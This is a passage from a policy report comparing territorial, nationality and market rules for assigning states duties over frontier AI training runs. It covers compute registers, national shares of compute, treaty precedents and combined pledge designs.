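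| Developer | Who directs the run | The home state, and the operator from its contract | The operator's customer may be a reseller |
| Ultimate parent | The home state | Company registries and auditors | Ownership can change during the run |
| Sites | The host states | Host inspectors and operators | The developer may leave one out |
| Compute | Which pledges' thresholds apply | Operators' billing records | Each operator sees only its own part |
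| Base model | Whether another state's developer made the original | Anyone who can compare the two sets of parameters | Distillation copies no parameters |
| Markets | The market states | Each market's regulator | Users may connect through foreign accounts |

Compute is the hardest entry to confirm. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from a data center's power and network use with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. H100 chips already contain counters for their operations, but these were built for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could tamper with them. A proposed guard processor, sealed in a case with the chip, would count FLOP and prevent double counting. No working prototype exists, and by one estimate development could take up to four years and widespread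 use another four. Until then, a register would have to rely on comparing several parties' records.

Chips could also help confirm the sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers.

Existing registers contain only some of these entries. From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file their names, main address, offices in the state and major owners (for a private company, everyone with 5% or more) before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The state publishes a list of the developers, but the law doesn't specifically require them to report a model's training sites, compute, base model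 or markets. On the market side, the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Matching the developers on the two lists would still not show where the training took place.

Every state should report what it knows about a training run as host, home or market, even if the run doesn't count under the rule its own pledge follows. If states reported only the runs that count for them, the register would miss the same runs the pledges miss. With fuller reports, the register's staff could find these gaps before training starts by looking up the rule of each state named in an entry. For example, if a company from B plans to train a model in A, but A counts by nationality and B by territory, the staff would see that neither state will test the model and could ask them to settle which one does.

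Separate filings would also expose errors. If the company declares 8 × 10^25 FLOP but its operators bill for enough chip time to perform 2 × 10^26, someone would have to explain the difference. A model on sale in C without a register number would suggest that A and B had missed a run or had not disclosed it. But no filing would reveal a secret run on undeclared chips if the resulting model never reached a customer. To detect one, states would need inspections and people inside the company willing to report it.

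An independent body would have to run the comparison. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regimes, which would audit data centers and collect reports on how customers use them. Developers won't want rivals to see their sites and compute, so the agency could publish each developer's name and markets and keep the rest confidential. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that American states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. For an international register, governments that trust each other less than American states do would have to build such a channel and pay for it in advance. The climate convention's members have not managed to pay in advance for theirs.

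## Which states gain and which lose under each rule?

A common register of training runs would cost money and expose national companies, so governments will look closely at what they must count under each attribution rule. They can sometimes benefit from counting more, because a duty to test a model gives a government grounds to demand access to it and perhaps to charge the developer. Without any such duty, a government may have no say over a model that its people use every day.

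### What each country hosts, owns and develops

Figures for the United States and China are much better than those for other countries. Blank cells mark shares without a comparable figure.

| Share of world total | AI compute on its soil | AI compute its companies own | Frontier models its developers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | At least 71% | 78% |
| China | About 10% | About 11%, measured by power | 17% |
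| EU | Under 5% | | 6% |
| Britain | | | 0% |
| UAE | | | 0% |
| Malaysia | | | 0% |
| Singapore | | | 0% |
| India | | | 0% |

The American and Chinese shares by location come from Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates, which are based on customs data and cover the period since 2022. They leave about 18% for all other countries. The EU figure comes from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a summary of estimates for 2025–26 by the bank MUFG. It doesn't clearly separate the chips located in a place from the chips controlled by that place's companies. China's share is especially uncertain. In May 2025, Epoch AI put it at 15% of the performance of known AI clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

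Epoch AI estimates from chip sales, company disclosures and press reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Counting other American owners, such as CoreWeave, would raise the American share. The Chinese figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures the chips in Epoch AI's ownership data by their electricity use. Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's, so China's share of computing power is probably lower than that figure.

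The last column uses *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), which counts 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by October 2025. American labs trained 28 of them, Chinese labs six and France's Mistral two. The count treats a model just above the threshold the same as one ten times larger, and it misses Chinese models whose developers don't disclose their compute. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* instead adds up training compute, with data to August 2026, and also finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

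Raising the compute threshold changes which states count as home states. Schwab and colleagues found that, by published estimates, Mistral had trained no model at the 10^26 FLOP level by July 30, 2026. A pledge with that threshold would therefore have attributed no models to the EU under a nationality rule.

National shares of AI use are harder to establish. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. Companies' usage reports don't provide national shares, because they cover the company's own products or measure how common AI is within each country. But a market rule based on where developers offer their models doesn't need these shares.

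Small differences between the columns mean little, because the figures have different dates and units. Computing power is also a rough guide to frontier development, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns the chips. These estimates are closer to what a nationality rule would count, but they cover too few companies to work out national shares.

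### The United States

The choice between territory and nationality barely changes the American share, which is around three-quarters either way, but it changes which governments can question American developers. Under a territorial rule, the UAE could ask to inspect OpenAI's runs in Abu Dhabi. A market rule would let every country where OpenAI offers a model ask for tests.

There is a reasonable case for giving the United States the largest duties. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The American government is in the best position to tax any profits the two American companies make from AI and to pay for testing.

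Members of Congress are more worried about foreign models coming in. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The chairmen's foreword compares these models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which mostly small, rural carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, despite a congressional warning in 2012. One group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". A market state would approach the problem this way, starting with what Americans use rather than where the models were trained.

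The committee doesn't speak for the administration, whose chip rule of November 2026 uses location and nationality and places lighter requirements on American companies. American policy isn't settled. On December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing, with a middle path as the more likely outcome.

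The United States would probably lose more than it gained under a general market rule. If developers offered all 36 models in Sieker's count everywhere, the United States would gain a claim over eight foreign models, while every other state would gain a claim over 28 American ones. The United States therefore has more to gain from its own rules on Chinese models than from a rule that applies equally to everyone.

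The chips and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also help Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Strict limits on those models could take business away from American cloud companies.

### China

China's share is 17% by developer and about 10% by location. Training on rented chips abroad may explain part of the difference, but these figures can't show that, because one counts models and the other counts computing power. Epoch AI's ownership data can't show it either, because chips that a Chinese developer rents from a Malaysian cloud don't count toward China's share.

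Smuggling makes even China's domestic compute total doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. A territorial report that left out the smuggled chips would show only about 1.3 million.

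If states agreed to cap training compute, a territorial rule would probably suit China best, because training on chips rented abroad would count towards other states' caps. This advantage could grow if Chinese developers can't get enough chips at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 without access to foreign memory. But Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's compute will rise to about 15% by 2031. The advantage also depends on foreign data centers accepting Chinese tenants, which American policy now makes harder.

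If the pledge is to test or report, China would probably prefer a nationality rule instead. A territorial rule would entitle Malaysia or Thailand to question Chinese developers that train models there and to tell other governments what they learned. It would also require China to account for chips on its own territory that it was not supposed to have. A nationality rule would give China more runs to report but leave it in charge of questioning its own companies.

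China's behavior fits this inference but doesn't prove it. The government asserted an interest in Chinese companies' activities abroad when it blocked the Manus sale and threatened countermeasures over the American chip rule. Neither action shows that it would accept a duty to test those companies' models.

China also has reason to dislike a market rule. The House committee describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on Chinese technology. This is a rival's interpretation, but if it is right, Beijing wouldn't want dozens of countries demanding tests before a release.

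*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. Under these criteria, responsibility for a training run on rented chips would usually fall to the developer, and so to its home state. Chinese companies and research institutes contributed to the report, but it does not represent any country's position.

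### States that host other countries' developers

The UAE and Malaysia would gain duties under a territorial rule but have almost none under a nationality rule. Both have data center projects large enough for frontier training, and neither had a developer in Sieker's count.

Liu and Turobov found similar differences in the wider AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, but four elements are located in Vietnam, including contract assembly and testing of chips. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one element is located in Switzerland.

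Whether a host state should want the duties depends largely on who pays for them. Suppose a developer spends $140 million renting chips for a training run, and a full safety test costs $2 million. If the host has to pay for the test, it loses $2 million. A 1.5% levy on the rent would raise $2.1 million, enough to cover the test. If the host only had to inspect the data center, for an assumed $300,000, the same levy would leave it with $1.8 million. A government might therefore reject a duty to test at its own expense but compete to host runs if it only had to inspect and a levy covered the cost.

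The levy is small compared with the 12–20% differences in production costs between countries in Lokshin's model, so it probably wouldn't drive many tenants away by itself.

Hosting also brings security risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A country that risks attack because it hosts a foreign developer could reasonably ask what the developer is training there.

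The UAE's state-backed company G42 has already accepted American security and reporting requirements in return for chips. This shows a willingness to trade information for access, though not necessarily a wish for international inspectors. If the UAE's own lab reached the frontier, a nationality rule would give the government duties and authority it doesn't have now.

Malaysia can expect to gain less from a nationality rule. Its interest in a territorial rule that it helped to write has probably grown since November 2026, when the United States began requiring licenses for chips going there. But territorial reporting could embarrass Malaysia, because an inspector would ask it to explain the gap Juniewicz found in its server trade with China.

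Singapore attracts companies as well as data centers, so what it stands to gain depends on how company nationality is defined. If nationality meant place of incorporation, Singapore could become responsible for a lab just because the lab's parent company was registered there. Singapore's earlier pause on new data centers suggests that it has less room to gain from a territorial rule than Malaysia does.

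### Britain, the EU and India

Britain's share also depends on how states define nationality. Britain has no models in the table because Google DeepMind's ultimate parent is American, although many of the lab's researchers work in London. Poleg divides each model equally among the countries associated with it, so a model associated with Britain and the United States would count as half British. That works for statistics but not for assigning a duty to test the model. If the British government wants more authority over DeepMind, it should prefer a market rule or one based on where researchers work. The prime minister's proposed Manchester Compact doesn't indicate which rule the government would choose.

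The EU chose a market rule in the AI Act. If all 36 models in Sieker's count were available in Europe, a market rule would attribute all of them to the EU, compared with two under a nationality rule. At $2 million per test, testing them would cost $72 million over about two and a half years, instead of $4 million. The EU could afford this, and in practice the AI Act requires developers to do much of the testing. In return, the EU gains authority over American and Chinese developers that the other rules would not give it.

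It is also trying to host more computing. Sieker describes plans for 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. Together they would have about 975,000, or nearly 6% of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That share would shrink before they opened, because world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. But at 40% utilization, each gigafactory could host three 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

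Sieker doubts that European developers would fill the gigafactories with frontier training, because Mistral is Europe's only leading lab, and recommends serving many smaller customers instead. If American or Chinese developers rented the space, a territorial rule would attribute their training runs to the EU. This might appeal to governments that already want to regulate those developers.

India has a very large market but no developer in Sieker's count. A market rule is therefore the quickest way for it to gain a say over frontier models, though this is an inference from its position rather than a stated policy. Having to pay for every test would also burden India more than the EU, because India is much poorer.

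### States with neither labs nor large data centers

A territorial rule wouldn't help most of the remaining countries soon. Several developing economies could produce computing power cheaply, but Lokshin finds that exporting it also requires credible power contracts, access to finance and political alignment with the buyers' countries.

A market rule would immediately give these states a claim, and some want one. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. These governments are trying to regulate models from companies they can't license or tax.

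A state gains less from a legal claim if it lacks the staff or authority to use it. In the same sample, almost all bodies that evaluate AI lacked the power to act on their findings. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A small country would have no good reason to spend $72 million testing 36 models when it could read another government's results for almost nothing.

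Poorer states may not put testing first. Schwab and colleagues observe that many governments consider a fair share of AI's benefits more urgent than reducing its risks, and want computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. Such a government might give up a claim to inspect a model in return for cheaper access to it. That could be sensible for the government, but one fewer state would check the model.

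These countries have also been unevenly represented in negotiations over international rules. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, of which five were Latin American and none was African. A market rule negotiated in the same way could give African governments formal rights but leave others to decide what the tests measure and who sees the results.

### How interests change with the pledge

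If states agree to a cap, how they set it can matter as much as the attribution rule. In the earlier example, A's companies use 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year at home, and a company from B uses another 2 × 10^26 on rented chips in A.

| A's cap (figures in 10^26 FLOP) | Territorial rule | Nationality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to A's past total | 6 allowed, 6 used | 4 allowed, 4 used |
| The same cap of 5 for every state | 5 allowed, 6 used | 5 allowed, 4 used |

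If every state has the same cap, A prefers the nationality rule, because a territorial rule would force it to turn away some training. If past use sets the cap, A prefers the territorial rule, because it would get a larger allowance, which it could keep if B's company left and give to its own developers or another tenant. B would want the opposite rule in each case.

A cap based on past frontier training would be especially bad for India under a nationality rule, since Indian developers had trained none of the models in Sieker's count. Such a cap would give the countries already at the frontier the right to stay there. India would do better with an equal cap or one that took population into account.

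Apart from the EU's choice of a market rule, the preferences below are inferences from each state's position.

| | Compute cap | Duty to test | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Little difference in its share | Nationality | Nationality for its own developers, market for Chinese models |
| China | Territory | Nationality | Nationality |
| UAE and Malaysia | Territory if past use sets the cap, nationality if caps are equal | Territory if developers pay, otherwise nationality | Probably territory |
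| EU and India | Depends mostly on how states set the cap | Market | Market |
| States with neither labs nor large data centers | Depends mostly on how states set the cap | Market, if someone else pays | Market |

China and the host states have the least stable preferences. They could support a territorial rule for one kind of pledge and oppose it for another without being inconsistent. States with large markets have a steadier interest in a market rule for tests and reports, because it gives them information about models that foreign companies control.

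The hosts' bargaining position may also weaken. 何映辰 reports that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, up from its average of 72% since 2022. If this continues, a territorial rule would attribute a growing share of runs to the United States. Europe 2031's projection implies a smaller American share, about 69% by 2031, but even then the UAE, Malaysia, Singapore and India would share about 11% with all other countries outside the United States, China and Europe.

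## Can one pledge combine the rules?

Many governments would prefer one attribution rule for a compute cap and another for safety tests, so a pledge built on a single rule may be hard to negotiate. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material cover what happens on a state's territory and some of what the state or its citizens do elsewhere. An AI pledge could also combine rules, but it would have to specify what each state must do when several are responsible for one model.

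### Chemical weapons and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons outright, and its Article VII sets out where and against whom each member must enforce the ban. A member must stop people and companies from breaking it "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction". It may not permit banned activity "in any place under its control", such as a military base abroad. It must also extend its criminal law to "natural persons, possessing its nationality", wherever they are.

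A natural person is a human being, so the last clause leaves out companies. If a company from state B made nerve gas in state A, A would have to act against the company, while B would only need a law allowing it to prosecute its citizens who took part. Members can go further. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, also covers what British-registered companies do abroad. An AI pledge with the convention's wording would cover American engineers at a data center in Thailand, but not necessarily the American company that employs them. To be sure of covering the company too, the pledge would have to mention companies explicitly.

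Members must also regulate peaceful uses of toxic chemicals. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide for governments, explains that this duty applies within a member's territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The OPCW (2025), which oversees the convention, distinguishes initial measures that every member must adopt from additional ones for members with chemical facilities to declare. An AI pledge could similarly ask little of a country without large data centers or developers. But even basic laws can take a long time. In 2003, six years after the convention took effect, only about a third of members reported laws covering all its key areas, and about 70 of 193 still fell short well over a decade later.

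Agreements on nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, use broader wording. Under the IAEA's model for Non-Proliferation Treaty agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a state accepts safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". A later IAEA document describes this as a shift from individual facilities to a state's full fuel cycle. The AI equivalent would be to follow all the training a state is responsible for, instead of inspecting one data center at a time.

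The word "control" would cause problems, though. A government clearly controls its own laboratory abroad, but it may not control a private developer that rents chips there, and private developers train most frontier models.

The nuclear model agreement also keeps an exporting state responsible for material until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. A pledge could use this rule when a developer moves a half-trained model from one host state to another. Because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied, the first host should remain responsible for any copy it still has.

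### Data centers in orbit

A data center on a satellite has no host state on the ground, but space law gives it something close to a host state. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. States must also authorize and supervise their private companies' activities in space, and are responsible for those activities. This is much stricter than the general law of state responsibility, which rarely treats a private company's conduct as the state's own.

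The Liability Convention of 1972 involves more states by making every "launching state" liable for damage. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several, they are jointly liable, so a victim can claim full compensation from any of them. They must also agree on which of them registers the object and therefore supervises it, but this does not release the others from liability.

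Suppose an operator from state E pays for a launch from state A, and a developer from state B rents the chips on board. A and E would normally both be launching states. If they agree that E registers the satellite, a territorial rule could treat E as the host. Only a launching state can register the satellite, so its owner would have less choice of registry than a shipowner has, but could still look for a lenient country to launch from.

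Joint liability is less useful for AI. The Liability Convention covers death, injury and property damage caused by a space object. If the satellite fell on a hospital in state D, D could claim compensation from A or E. But if a model trained on the satellite shut down the hospital's computers, the convention probably wouldn't apply, because the model, not the satellite, would have caused the damage.

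Inspectors couldn't easily visit the chips either, so they would have to count them before launch and then rely on the operator's records and the ground stations that exchange data with the satellite. Each station is on some state's territory, and that state could at least cut the station's connection.

Attributing AI training in orbit was not an urgent problem in early 2026, when companies had launched far less hardware than they planned to. The American company Starcloud had launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025. At 40% utilization, that chip would need about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In January 2026, SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centers. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. If SpaceX registered its satellites in the United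 States, launched them from there and trained xAI's models on them, both the territorial and nationality rules would attribute the training to the United States. Training by foreign tenants on rented satellites would be harder to attribute.

### Draft treaties for AI

Article I of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The draft does not define "jurisdictions", but the word presumably extends the duty beyond a party's borders.

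Most of the detailed duties are assigned by territory. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared site and submit a register of the chips, which it would update at least every 90 days. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a party would report the code, the data and the expected compute, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Attribution matters little at this step because the same two governments would approve every such run, wherever it took place.

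Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. Developers from those states could still rent chips in a member's data centers, where inspectors would monitor them, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could ban such rentals too. The host state would therefore be responsible for runs by developers whose home state had not joined.

The draft addresses a cross-border case most directly in its restrictions on AI research. If a company in one state hires someone in a second state to operate chips in a third, each state would have to stop the part of the project within its reach. This works for a ban because the project fails if any one of the three states acts. It may not work for a safety test, since three states that each do part of the test may not produce a complete one.

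The draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, however the party found out and whichever state, if any, the run is attributed to. An ordinary pledge could adopt the reporting requirement alone. This would cover some runs not attributed to any state, and a government could no longer stay silent about a suspicious run because it was attributed to another state.

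The draft also has to cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A state outside the draft treaty would have good reason to call it overreach, because parties could, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force to stop superintelligence development in a country that had never agreed to the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states could invoke self-defense. That argument depends on the size of the danger and wouldn't justify attacking a data center over a missed safety test. A more modest pledge can therefore use the draft treaty's registers and reports but not its means of enforcement.

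*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a shorter draft. Parties would report the amounts and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and regulate developers active under their jurisdiction. They would also ban the development, possession and use of models above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would cover a stolen or downloaded model even in a country where nobody sells it. The draft has no rule for dividing the work when several states are responsible, which is tolerable for a ban but not for a duty to test.

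### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organization that would certify states. A state would qualify if its laws met an agreed minimum and it could enforce them. In one version, the organization would license models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. Data center operators couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and they would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

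Certified states would refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. The scheme uses all three attribution rules, because data center licenses follow territory, company licenses mostly follow nationality, and the import ban follows the deployment market.

However, the import ban depends on where a model was trained, so a developer from an uncertified state could avoid it by training in a certified one. The host state's license system would then have to cover that developer, but the outline of the three licenses doesn't specify which state should license a foreign company. A pledge could make the host state responsible whenever the developer's home state has no certificate.

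Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar airlines based in countries that don't. China accepts foreign flight crew licenses only if the issuing country meets the same standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) also draws this comparison and suggests access to AI technology or computing resources as a reward for joining. These precedents help answer the charge of overreach, because the importing state only sets conditions for entering its own market, as the two most important states in AI already do for foreign airlines and crews.

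A small country couldn't easily build a regulator for frontier models. Under the certification proposal, the international organization would monitor companies at the country's request, while the country's own government would impose any penalties. States with leading developers would use their own regulators, so their companies wouldn't have to share secrets with an international body.

The scheme in Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* could begin with just a few major states. A promise to apply the import ban would be one condition of certification. A government that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk its own certificate, so it would have to work to avoid enforcement.

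The scheme would be much weaker against the United States. American pressure on a small country's airlines works because those airlines want to fly to the United States, but many countries depend on American models and might not give them up over a missing certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others might follow. Certification is more promising for small hosts and for new developers that need foreign customers.

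### All three grounds at once

The simplest combined pledge would make each state responsible for training on its soil, for its companies' training anywhere, and for models offered to its people. Suppose again that a company from B trains a model in A and sells it in C. When each state could choose one of the three rules or make no pledge, 27 of the 64 combinations left the model uncovered. If every state that joins accepts all three responsibilities, the model is uncovered in only one of the 64, when all three states stay out. C isn't responsible until the model is on sale, so the training run is uncovered in four of the 64, when A and B both stay out.

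This coverage could be very expensive. If 100 market states each ran a $2 million test, the tests would cost $200 million in total, more than the $140 million in chip rent assumed earlier for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A small host would have to test models it may not have the staff to understand. Companies would also complain that a country with a handful of customers could demand the same access to a model as their own government.

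Mutual recognition would remove much of the repetition. C could accept B's test if B used an agreed method and gave C the results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, has indicators for the groundwork, including whether a country's national accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement. Such arrangements help countries trust each other's certificates in general, but states would still have to agree on what counts as a good test of a frontier model.

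Recognition wouldn't help with a compute cap, for which the pledge would still need a single rule.

### One state first, with others in reserve

A layered pledge gives the main duty to one state and lets the others act if that state fails. The International Criminal Court works this way, taking a case only when states with jurisdiction are "unwilling or unable" to deal with it properly. The global minimum tax does too, letting other governments collect any of the minimum tax that the first government doesn't.

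For a frontier model, B could be responsible first because it can question the developer. A and C would act only if B failed to, and they shouldn't have to take over B's job. If B doesn't arrange a safety test, A can tell the data center not to provide the chips, even though it may have no access to the model, and C can keep the finished model off its market. These duties take far fewer resources than a full safety test and use powers that A and C already have.

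The pledge would need short deadlines. Suppose B must file its test plan 30 days before training starts and doesn't. The dispute procedure drafted by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain. With the same deadlines, A would still have more than three weeks to stop the run from starting.

B could avoid this by filing a plan on time and then running a careless test. A missing document is easy to prove, but A would have to accuse B of bad faith to show that a test was poor. If A needed B's agreement before acting, the reserve would be useless. The treaty draft has this weakness. It requires consensus for a challenge inspection in a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. A better rule would let A and C act within their own territory and markets without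 anyone's permission, and let B appeal afterwards.

A more serious objection is that host and home are often the same state. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and so are the developers of most frontier models. If the US government neglected its duty over an American company's training run on American soil, no other host could withhold the chips. Market states could refuse the model, but if the developer kept it for internal use, they could only threaten to restrict sales of its other products. The reserve would work best when developers rent chips abroad and worst for most of today's frontier models.

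A state might also leave the pledge. For a treaty that caps training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. A 90-day training run that started on the day B gave notice would finish before B left, though the company might not release the model until after B had left. A and C would keep their duties either way.

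### A separate duty for each state

The third design gives each state the work it can do best. The host reports compute, the home state oversees testing, and market states control release. This is close to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's recommendation that responsibility should follow control, information and the ability to respond. Yearly compute totals also follow a single rule, since only hosts count FLOP.

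A small host would have less to do than under the first design. It would keep a register and admit inspectors, at the cost of $300,000 assumed earlier, while the home state would either pay for the $2 million test or require it. Large states could also cover some of the host's cost. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members of the Executive Council fund the international body's regular budget, so the United States and China would pay for it at first.

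Hosts would do better to register chips than buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking mainly chips because distributed training lets many data centers work as one, and secret data centers may be hard to find. Verification is also easier when fewer states host the chips, because fewer governments have to cooperate.

The main danger is that a state responsible for one of the steps hasn't joined the pledge. If the home state is missing, the host can report a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the market states can see the model go on sale, but no state has a duty to test it. The pledge could fix this by barring the release of any model without a recognized test, which would give the developer a reason to arrange a test with another member.

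Market states would also need to know that the model on sale is the one the home state tested, because a developer could train it further after the test. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible check using trusted execution environments, protected parts of a computer that can be set to run only code both sides have approved. The check would confirm that the same code and parameters were present during the test and in the released product. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-equipped government. For an ordinary company, a weaker check with penalties for false statements might be enough.

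### How the designs handle the hard cases

| Case | All three grounds | One state first | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company from B rents chips in A and sells in C | All three states report and test | B tests, and A or C steps in if B doesn't | A reports, B tests, C controls release |
| The company trains at sites in E, F and G | Each host reports and tests the whole run | B tests, and the hosts withhold chips if B doesn't | Each host reports its part, a register adds them up, B tests |
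| The company moves to N, which hasn't joined | Host and market states still have full duties | Host and market states step in | Nobody has to test |
| The company publishes the weights | Market states have duties, but too late | B must test first, and only the host can step in before release | C can't control the release |

Training split across several host states is the hardest case for the layered pledge, because a single host unwilling to withhold its chips could provide enough for the run to continue. All the hosts would have to promise to withhold their chips together. If the pledge instead required a host to test the model, it would have to specify which host.

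Relocation matters less when a pledge uses several grounds. A developer that moves its headquarters still needs chips and customers, and under the first two designs it would escape completely only if its headquarters, chips and customers were all outside the agreement. With separate duties, however, moving the headquarters outside the agreement leaves no state responsible for testing.

Open weights require a change to the third design. Someone in C can download a model that the developer published in B, whether or not C approves. The home state must therefore control the release of weights, and market states can control only later commercial use. If someone else fine-tunes the model, their state would take on the home state's role for those changes.

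If a company uses a model only internally, market states have no release to regulate. The company's home state would then have to oversee the model's use as well as its testing, and the host state would be the only other state able to control it directly.

| Test | All three grounds | One state first | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Best | Good if reserve states act in time | Weak if one state is missing |
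| No unwanted double counting | Worst | Good | Good |
| Real control | Poor for many market states | Good | Best |
| Proof | Many reports to compare | Easy for a missed deadline, hard for a poor test | Good if states share records |
| Resistance to relocation | Best | Good | Weak for testing |
| Fairness | Heavy burden on small hosts | Light unless the home state fails | Each state does work it can manage |

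States could combine the second and third designs. The host would report compute, the home state would test, and the market states would control commercial release, with a backup for each task. If the home state didn't arrange a test, the host would withhold the chips. If the host didn't report, the developer's own declaration to its home state would reveal the run, as long as the developer was honest. Small hosts would have an extra duty, but it would mainly be to refuse service to customers without the required documents.
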